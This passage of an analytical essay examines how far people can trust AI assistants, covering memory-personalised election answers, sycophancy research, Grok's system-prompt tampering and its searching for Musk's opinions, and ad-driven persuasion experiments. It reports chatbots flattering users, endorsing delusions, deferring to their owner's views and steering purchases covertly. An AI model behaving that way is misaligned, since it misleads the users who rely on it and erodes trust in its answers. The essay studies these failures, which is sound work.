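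A model does not acquire this ability just by becoming more accurate. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, a medical test in which models with high scores on ordinary medical questions could still fail to notice when the correct answer was missing from the options. But testers can measure *s* and *f* just as they measure accuracy. A reliabilist can therefore accept that users need to know when a system is failing and still deny that the system has to explain its answers.

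This seems right for failures that somebody thought to test for, but not for others. An accuracy test would not count a true sentence from a disguised campaign site as an error, so a warning built to predict errors would not appear beside it. NewsGuard and NPR found the problem because the chatbots displayed their links and outsiders could count them. That is a better argument for transparency than the hope that each user will inspect the answers she gets.

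### Humility, access and being taken seriously

Karnatak and colleagues, of Oxford, would not consider a tested warning sufficient. Their August 2026 proposal concerns professional work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as law and medicine. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer, verify it, contest it or decline to rely on it. They do not assume that the system believes anything, but it has to meet three conditions.

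*Epistemic humility* means that the system makes its limits clear while the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A standing disclaimer is not enough, because the system must also tell the user what to do about the limitation and must not drop the warning later in the conversation. A judge fined lawyers over invented court opinions that ChatGPT had confirmed when one of them asked. A more cautious first answer would not have helped them if ChatGPT had still confirmed the opinions later.

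Warnings also have to be rare enough to be informative. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA, an assistant that answers from a fixed collection of reports. When it had about 50 reports, it declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing.

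*Epistemic access* means that the user can in practice inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. This develops Craig's idea that a good informant must be recognisable as one. The user must be able to see whether the evidence supports the claim, see why the system selected that source, and correct the answer. The voter could read the Beacon page that ChatGPT linked to, but had no way of knowing why ChatGPT had chosen that site over a real newspaper.

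The remaining condition is *resistance to epistemic injustice*. The term comes from Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker who wrote against gullibility). Her central case is a speaker whose hearers believe her less than she deserves because they are prejudiced. Karnatak and colleagues require a system to treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge and questions count. They cite IatroBench, a test in which models gave fuller guidance when the same clinical problem seemed to come from a doctor. A psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient got a suggestion to see a professional. An AI judge found no harm in 73% of the answers that a physician considered harmful for withholding help. They also cite an audit of résumé ranking in which models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons when only the names differed.

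Karnatak and colleagues hold that no condition can make up for another, so an average score is misleading. They support this by imagining systems that meet two conditions but lack the third, each with its own defect. This doesn't prove that relying on such a system is never warranted. Suppose an assistant states a rule of tenancy law with far too much confidence but links to the statute, and the tenant reads it and finds the rule there. Her belief is now well supported, and the assistant's lack of humility has done no harm. Karnatak and colleagues reply that someone who sees only confidence has little reason to open the link. That is a good reason to design systems that give warnings, but it concerns how often people check, so it doesn't apply to the tenant, who did check.

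Their condition about injustice also seems to combine two complaints. One is that a patient may get a less detailed answer than a doctor would, which is plainly a matter of warrant because she has less reason to rely on it. The other is that a system may ignore what other communities know about other subjects. This gives those communities a serious grievance, but if the system answers the patient well, it is harder to see why her belief about her own dose is unwarranted.

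### Competence, proof of error and the institutions around a system

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google published their proposal for AI systems that search for, select and produce information with little human direction. Their first requirement, which Karnatak and colleagues take for granted, is *demonstrable competence*. Experts would set a standard for each field, and a system would have to meet it before widespread use. The system would also have to stay up to date. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should revise what it says about the Catholic Church's views where they have changed. It should also be able to judge how trustworthy its sources are. Marchal and colleagues observe that current tests largely check whether claims trace back to a source and whether the citations are correct. An answer that accurately repeated the Beacon would do well on such a test.

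Their second requirement, *falsifiability*, is that a system present its claims in a form that lets people disprove them. It should be able to list its evidence, describe how it weighed conflicting sources and state what would overturn its conclusion. The last would be especially useful to a layperson. If the assistant tells the tenant that the landlord owes her the money unless he sent an itemised list of repairs within 30 days, she may remember a letter that she hadn't thought to mention. She can use that condition even if the rest of the explanation is unfaithful. Marchal and colleagues concede that written reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact, and that the mere presence of an explanation can create misplaced confidence.

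They also require *epistemically virtuous behaviour*, which includes avoiding false statements, being honest about the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs in response to evidence. They judge this by what the system does, regardless of its inner states. Much of what Karnatak and colleagues call humility fits this requirement.

The larger difference is that Marchal and colleagues think the system and its user need outside support. People trust human experts partly because of peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty, and AI systems would need something similar. Their suggestions include public standards for acceptable error in fields such as medicine, open records of corrections, and "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of reference material that libraries and universities vet and protect. They also want signed records of who produced a piece of content and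 on whose authority.

### An accurate oracle and an unreliable clerk

Two hypothetical assistants, an oracle and a clerk, illustrate what each proposal implies. Independent tests have shown that the oracle answers questions about deposits correctly 99% of the time, but it gives no reasons, sources or warnings. The clerk quotes its sources, flags uncertain answers, accepts corrections and treats every user alike, but 40% of its answers are wrong.

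| | The oracle | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Computational reliabilism | Passes | Fails |
| Karnatak and colleagues | Fails on access and humility | Can meet all three conditions, but lacks the accuracy they presuppose |
| Marchal and colleagues | Fails on falsifiability | Fails on competence |

Both proposals reject the oracle, which is too strict a judgment of the tenant's belief. If she knows about the tests and her case is like those tested, a 99% record is a very good reason to believe the answer, much as a strong record could justify a patient in accepting a diagnosis. Rejecting the oracle makes more sense for the professionals Karnatak and colleagues have in mind. A lawyer has to give a court legal grounds, and "the oracle is usually right" is not one. The tenant will have the same problem if her landlord refuses to pay.

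Scoring the oracle's tests also requires somebody else who knows the answers. Marchal and colleagues point out that this stops working once a system's knowledge exceeds that of the people testing it. They propose that evaluators should then examine the system's reasoning, including whether it is consistent and leads to testable claims. This is possible only if the system offers its reasoning.

Marchal and colleagues deal better with the clerk. Karnatak and colleagues presuppose accuracy but don't make it one of their conditions or say how much is enough. By their definition, a system that clearly marks its bad answers gives users adequate grounds not to rely on them, so the clerk could count as trustworthy even though nobody should take its word. It might still be worth using. If each answer takes ten minutes to check and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, the tenant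 will need an average of 1/0.6 attempts to reach a correct answer. That takes about 17 minutes, compared with a weekend in the library. If she doesn't check, she will believe something false four times in ten.

Even a careful user could not have checked the Beacon, because its publisher's name was missing from the site. The signed records that Marchal and colleagues propose could supply the name, but only if publishers took part, and a campaign that disguises itself as a newspaper has good reason not to. Marchal and colleagues also warn that a missing signature could cast doubt on honest work, and that a signature shows who made something, not whether it is true. In this case the name might have been enough, because a voter who knew that a campaign's supporters had published all sixteen stories about McCann would have had reason to discount the description "most detailed".

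## ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms: answers that depend on who asks

Two voters who ask ChatGPT the same question may get different answers because its memory feature draws on each user's earlier conversations, including things they never asked it to remember. If a user once mentioned where she works, that can affect the answer when she asks whom to vote for. Audits usually miss this because researchers send their questions through an API, which doesn't draw on the history in users' accounts.

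The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that Princeton researchers ran in people's own ChatGPT accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November, they recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intentions, but the researchers did not pass this information on to ChatGPT. A browser extension sent each question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, and one asked how the tariffs had affected the country.

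The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. The researchers measured how much answers with memory differed from answers without it, then subtracted the difference between two answers given in the same setting. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models were given all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

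Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread). The gap between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without it, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so they attribute the shift to what the answers emphasised. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item also titled *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

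### What a tenth of a standard deviation could mean

This effect is small, averaging about 0.08 points on the judges' scale. That average could mean that every answer changed a little, or that one answer in 36 changed by three points and the rest didn't change. Some answers did change a lot. ChatGPT gave one Michigan Democrat, whose main concern was protecting democracy, a neutral answer (0) without memory, but with memory it recommended the Democratic candidate, an answer the judges rated −3.

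In the other published example, a Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for if they cared most about prescription drug costs. ChatGPT's answer was rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so it moved towards the user's party by becoming neutral. The Algorithms+Elections Project concludes that personalised answers contain "more partisan slant", but the gap it measures would be the same if memory had removed slant. The scale also doesn't measure accuracy. If one candidate had a detailed plan to lower drug prices and the other had none, a good answer might well favour the first.

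If a model used as a judge always leaned left, it would lean left on all four answers, so the comparison would cancel out its bias. But the judges might also rate an answer differently if it mentions a personal detail, such as the user's job, which shows that ChatGPT used memory. The comparison would not remove that effect, though human raters could test for it. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

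The audit may also understate how much answers depend on who asks, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a separate MIT team studying the same question thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. But one member, Adam Berinsky, says voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

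### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A cruder case suggests how a model can come to favour its users' views without anyone intending it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the updated model uncritically praising virtually any idea and supporting outright delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the model's previous version the next day.

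This behaviour is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what the user already believes or wants to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to post-training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

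The clicks would have this effect because a user who wrongly believes, for example, that her landlord owes her money will probably like an answer that agrees with her. She can't mark it down for an error she hasn't noticed.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such tests and to let behavioural problems block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on the ChatGPT models of August 2026, covers hallucinations and emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well test for it without publishing the results, but that would still leave users without a figure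 to consult.

### How often models agree when they should not

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when the context does not justify it, as when a model endorses a false claim. Counting all agreement would be a poor measure, since people are often right. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from particular invented users, designed to draw agreement from a model, and labelled each claim in advance as, for example, false or contested. They then gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

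The profile raised the rate of unjustified agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly lowered the rate, so extra text alone does not explain the rise. Even without a profile, the models were less likely to correct the people least likely to look for a correction elsewhere. They wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

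The users were synthetic and the messages were meant to be hard to resist, so these are not everyday rates. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The differences between models are encouraging, though, because they show that a model can receive a profile and hardly change its verdicts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also doubt that people simply reward flattery. In one set of human comparisons used for training, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another set, which sampled people in five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The researchers did not train models on these comparisons, and OpenAI's explanation concerned clicks from its own users, so the result doesn't refute that explanation.

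Training can also make a model sycophantic through the instructions given to an AI judge. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 such values and trained a small model on each value and on its opposite. Training for the values produced about 3 points more unjustified agreement than training for their opposites.

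The way memory systems store information may add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models that used extracted memories than in models that read the earlier chats directly. Perhaps a summary keeps a user's opinion but drops the doubts she expressed about it. Removing her opinions might not be enough to fix this. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that, in debates, minimal demographic details were enough to make a model noticeably more open to the user's view.

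### Why an echo is weak evidence

Suppose the tenant tells her assistant that she thinks the landlord owes her the money, then asks whether he does. Left to itself, the assistant gets such questions right 90% of the time. But in half of all conversations, chosen at random, it repeats whatever the user believes. If he owes the money, it will agree with her whenever it echoes her, and 90% of the time otherwise. If he doesn't, it will still agree whenever it echoes her, and 10% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore

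$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.95}{0.55} \approx 1.7$$

instead of 9. If she started with even odds, she should now be 63% confident, not 90%. If it disagrees with her, it can't be echoing her, and the ratio is 0.45/0.05, which is still 9. So she should take its disagreement as seriously as ever. People who enjoy agreement and argue with corrections are doing roughly the reverse.

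An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal any of this. If users are right 90% of the time, the assistant is too when it echoes them. If it is also right 90% of the time when it doesn't echo them, its overall score is the same as that of an assistant that never echoes anyone.

Half is a deliberately high figure, and nothing in the Princeton audit suggests that ChatGPT echoes people so often. But much less echoing can do a lot of damage to a very accurate source. If an assistant echoes the user in a fraction *e* of cases and is otherwise right with probability *a*, its agreement has the ratio

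$$\frac{e + (1-e)a}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

which can never exceed 1/*e*. With 99% accuracy and no echoing, the ratio is 99. Echoing in only 5% of cases reduces it to about 17, and no improvement in accuracy could raise it above 20. As models learn more, sycophancy may therefore become the main limit on how much their agreement is worth.

The tenant can get around this by asking as if she were the landlord. If the assistant then says the landlord has to pay, it is disagreeing with the person it takes her to be, so its answer has the full ratio of 9. With memory on, though, this may fail because the assistant may already have a record that she is a tenant with a grievance.

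Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that the damage can build up over a conversation even if the user reasons perfectly. Suppose she has seen some data *d*₀ and proposes a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with a new example *d*₁ that it picked to fit her hypothesis. She takes the example to be a fair sample of the world. Averaged over all the hypotheses that users might propose and the examples they would get, belief in any hypothesis *h* stays where it was:

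$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = P(h \mid d_0)$$

As a group, users get no closer to the truth. Meanwhile each of them becomes surer of whatever she happened to guess.

In one experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many people first guess that the numbers go up by two, but the real rule was only that all three were even. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example, the guess seems confirmed. Among the numbers up to 100, there are 48 sequences of even numbers that go up by two and 125,000 sequences of any three even numbers. Someone who thinks the example was drawn at random should therefore consider it about 2,600 times likelier under the narrower rule. A random sequence of even numbers, such as 40-6-18, would have refuted the guess.

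Of the people who saw random even sequences, 29.5% found the rule. Of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to show, 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people who used a chatbot told to be sycophantic. GPT-5.1 may just have chosen tidy sequences resembling 2-4-6, which wouldn't be sycophancy in the usual sense but would have the same effect on the user.

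Users do not seem to notice the problem, and may even prefer models that have it. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article for Prism Agenda, summarises a study that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March. They selected about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and AI models took the writer's side in 51% of them. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again.

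### What may depend on the asker

An answer can still properly depend on facts about the user that affect what is true in her case, or on what she needs in order to understand it. A tenant in Ohio and a tenant in Texas need different answers about the law because different statutes apply to them. A child and a geologist need different explanations of a volcano, but the claims about the volcano can stay the same. What the user already believes, or would like to be true, should not change the assistant's conclusion on a question of fact.

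Medical questions usually fit this rule. An assistant that remembered the scurvy patient's stomach bypass could reach a better diagnosis. If it also remembered that she distrusts surgeons, that could reasonably affect how it brought up an operation, but not its estimate of the operation's chance of success.

Voting advice is harder, since whom the Michigan Democrat should vote for depends partly on what she values. She asked about protecting democracy, which one voter may take to mean wider access to voting and another to mean stricter checks on who votes. Memory could help ChatGPT guess which she meant, but it should then tell her that it is answering a more specific question than the one she typed. Otherwise she may mistake a recommendation based on her own values for an impartial finding about the candidates. ChatGPT should give everyone the same answer about what a candidate has promised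 or how that candidate voted on a bill.

The tariffs question is harder still. Suppose ChatGPT tells a farmer mainly about lost exports and a steelworker mainly about protected jobs. Each answer may be true and relevant to its reader. But both asked how tariffs had affected *the country*, and they could come away with opposite conclusions. The rule forbids this, even though no single sentence in either answer breaks it. The Princeton researchers think they found this kind of difference, and the changes they found were largest on questions about the news. If the farmer had asked how tariffs affected farms like his, emphasizing exports would have been fine.

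An expert's opinion seems to be an exception. If a structural engineer tells an assistant that she thinks a beam is unsafe, her opinion is evidence, and a sensible adviser would give it some weight. *PersistBench* (2026) shows models deferring to users whose stored profiles claimed expertise, even when the users' opinions were clearly wrong. Even when the deference is reasonable, the engineer can't treat the assistant's agreement as a second opinion, because it is partly based on her own. A colleague who hasn't already heard her opinion doesn't have this problem when reading the assistant's answer.

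### The case for personalisation

Companies have good reasons to personalise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, argues that a single default can't suit every user. It offers more personalisation as part of the remedy, so that users can control how ChatGPT behaves. Good teachers and doctors also adapt to each person, and an assistant that forgot everything would make a patient repeat her history each time. People have long chosen newspapers that share their outlook, and a newspaper's slant is probably much larger than 0.10 standard deviations.

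The newspaper comparison is incomplete because readers generally know which way their paper leans, so they can discount what it prints or buy another one. A ChatGPT user sees only her own answer, and she may never have told ChatGPT which party she supports. Control over tone is also different from control over conclusions. Someone who asks for a warmer tone hasn't asked for more agreement, though training may produce both.

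Most of the benefits of personalisation don't require the model to know what the user thinks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. A system could tell the model about a user's stomach bypass but not their political party. That will be difficult when the same detail is relevant to the question and also hints at the user's politics, as with a voter who works on an oil rig and asks about safety. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants can tell when to use a stored memory and when to suppress it. For questions about public affairs, a simpler safeguard would be a button that shows an answer produced without memory beside the personalised one. The Michigan voter could then have seen the neutral version before she read the recommendation.

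## Grok's instructions and advertising in chatbots: the owner's interest in the answer

Switching off memory removes the user's history from an answer but leaves the company's instructions in place. On 14 May 2025, one such instruction led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Grok answers questions on Musk's social network X when people tag it in a post. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then delivered a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when someone else asked about the salary of the pitcher Max Scherzer, Grok replied about "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are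 the victims of a campaign to exterminate them.

The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, and that Musk had accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for such a genocide. These facts don't establish that the instruction came from the company's leadership, though it is natural to suspect so. Grok's report that it had an instruction was credible because the prompt is part of the model's input, but the prompt would not have shown who had approved the change.

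xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised further checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The most unusual measure, which IT-Online describes, was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that anyone could read and comment on each change.

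This was the second such incident that year. In February, users who asked Grok for its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the reply of Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, who blamed an employee for changing the prompt without asking anyone. Babuschkin added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

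### The model that looked up its owner's opinion

In July 2025, people noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to the log of its work, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, it ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of both cases. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

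The system prompt instructed Grok to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions, and nothing in it called for this behaviour. Willison guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's views as a clue to its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", regardless of earlier statements by Musk, xAI or previous versions of Grok. xAI had already promised to fix the model itself.

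The published prompt would therefore have wrongly reassured a reader. The search log showed the behaviour, and it is better evidence than the written reasoning discussed earlier because it records something the system did.

Published prompts can also be incomplete. That same month Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI partly blamed an instruction not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, but Willison found no such text in its published prompt history. xAI was copying the prompts over by hand, and he urged it to automate the process. A published prompt is the company's own account of what it told the model. Most companies did not publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models, and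 that Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose those of the services they hosted.

In November 2025, Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that such posts then disappeared and that Musk blamed users for manipulating the bot.

In October 2026, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times each, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The headline figure in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) leaves out refusals and minor candidates. According to the counts in Yam News' *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), Grok 4.7 named a Republican in 952 of its 1,437 answers (66%), and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat in 1,082 (75%).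 The researchers used the API, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

Grok's answers may not reflect Musk's politics. The OpenAI model leaned at least as far the other way, and the two models may have read different sources. When the researchers turned off web search and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races, so its choices probably depended a lot on what it found online. But this test changed the question as well as the search, so it can't separate the two effects. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that the researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of Grok's requests. Seventeen months after xAI started publishing prompts, outsiders still could not be sure that they had seen all of Grok's instructions.

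### Why a slight slant is hard to see

A company's system prompt applies to every conversation with its chatbot, so a bias in it can reach far more people than one person's bias usually does. A man who recommends his brother's garage misleads a few acquaintances, many of whom know about the brother, and the others can ask another driver. The Decoder's *xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes tests by The New York Times in which short edits to the prompt, such as telling the model to be "politically incorrect", shifted Grok's answers quickly and cheaply.

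Suppose a million people ask an assistant which of two equally good phones to buy, and it recommends each phone half the time. The company then adds a line to the assistant's instructions that raises one phone's share to 60%. About 100,000 people now get a different recommendation. Each of them sees one sensible answer, which is only 1.2 times as likely with the added line as without it. An outsider would have to suspect the phone recommendations, then ask the question about 200 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

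The May instruction came to light quickly because it affected Grok's replies to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, many readers would have taken the replies for Grok's ordinary view. Having a friend ask Grok the same question wouldn't have helped them, because the instruction would have shaped that answer too.

A newspaper proprietor can also slant what millions of people read. But those readers all see the same page, and rival papers can quote it, whereas a chatbot's answers are mostly private. One advantage of chatbots over both the proprietor and the man with the brother is that researchers can ask them the same question as often as they like.

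### What advertisers can buy

Most owners have a financial interest in the answer, which is more ordinary than Musk's political one. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or the cheap Go subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past reactions to ads, so someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. The test excluded users OpenAI believed were under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

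OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year by the end of August. By 21 October, it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google shows labelled ads beside the answers in AI Mode, its conversational search. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended them to ten more countries in October and, in the US, to follow-up questions. In December, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reported that Google's main assistant would get ads next.

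OpenAI promises that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers and that they will always be labeled and visually separate. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". No public evidence shows that OpenAI has broken this promise. But the promise covers only what advertisers can buy, and OpenAI has its own interest in the answer because most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as sales. Suppose the tenant asks how to get a stain out of the carpet before she moves out. If ChatGPT suggests a professional cleaner, she may click on an ad for one. OpenAI would then earn more than if ChatGPT had suggested baking soda and she had closed the window, even though no cleaner paid to influence the answer.

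This would matter if revenue ever influenced training, even indirectly. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* points out that OpenAI now has something different to optimise for. The thumbs-up signal behind the sycophantic update had also looked beneficial. Pixel Envy also recalls that the coloured background of Google's ads faded to white over the years, so a label that is clear in 2026 may not stay clear.

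Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and bought Super Bowl commercials to say so, as AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads but dropped them in February 2026, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* (2026) on the anonymous site chatgptads-info.pages.dev. Refusing ads is good business for such companies. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up relatively little and gains a selling point against a much larger rival. The refusal may still be sincere, but the policy could change if the business did, and a company that depends on subscriptions also has a reason to tell customers what they like to hear.

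### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when the sales pitch is inside the answer, which OpenAI says it does not allow. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

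| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

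Listing the sponsored books first had little effect on its own, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. Hiding the intention halved the detection score but also roughly halved the effect, measured as the increase over the 20% expected by chance. The five models did not differ significantly.

The extent of the harm is less clear. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so a persuaded reader may have ended up with a book as good as the one she would otherwise have chosen. People in the persuasion groups were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points.

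The harm is plain when the sponsored product is worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also reports that a short request for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. Presumably it is harder to recommend the more expensive flight when the prices are side by side. Asking for a table is therefore useful, but users have to suspect bias first, and in the book experiment fewer than a quarter of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any.

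In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable. Yet *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which people often failed to recognise such ads and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But if people seldom notice steering, it would have little effect on those measures even when it was happening.

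### When disclosure backfires

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in a 2005 paper, "The Dirt on Coming Clean". Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. When the advisers who were paid more for high estimates had to disclose this, they raised their suggestions by about four dollars on average. Participants discounted the advice, but by too little, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

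Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect people to apply to their advice, and that they feel entitled to do so because they have given fair warning. Later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Chatbot users usually decide in private and have less reason to worry about offending the chatbot, so this problem is probably smaller for them.

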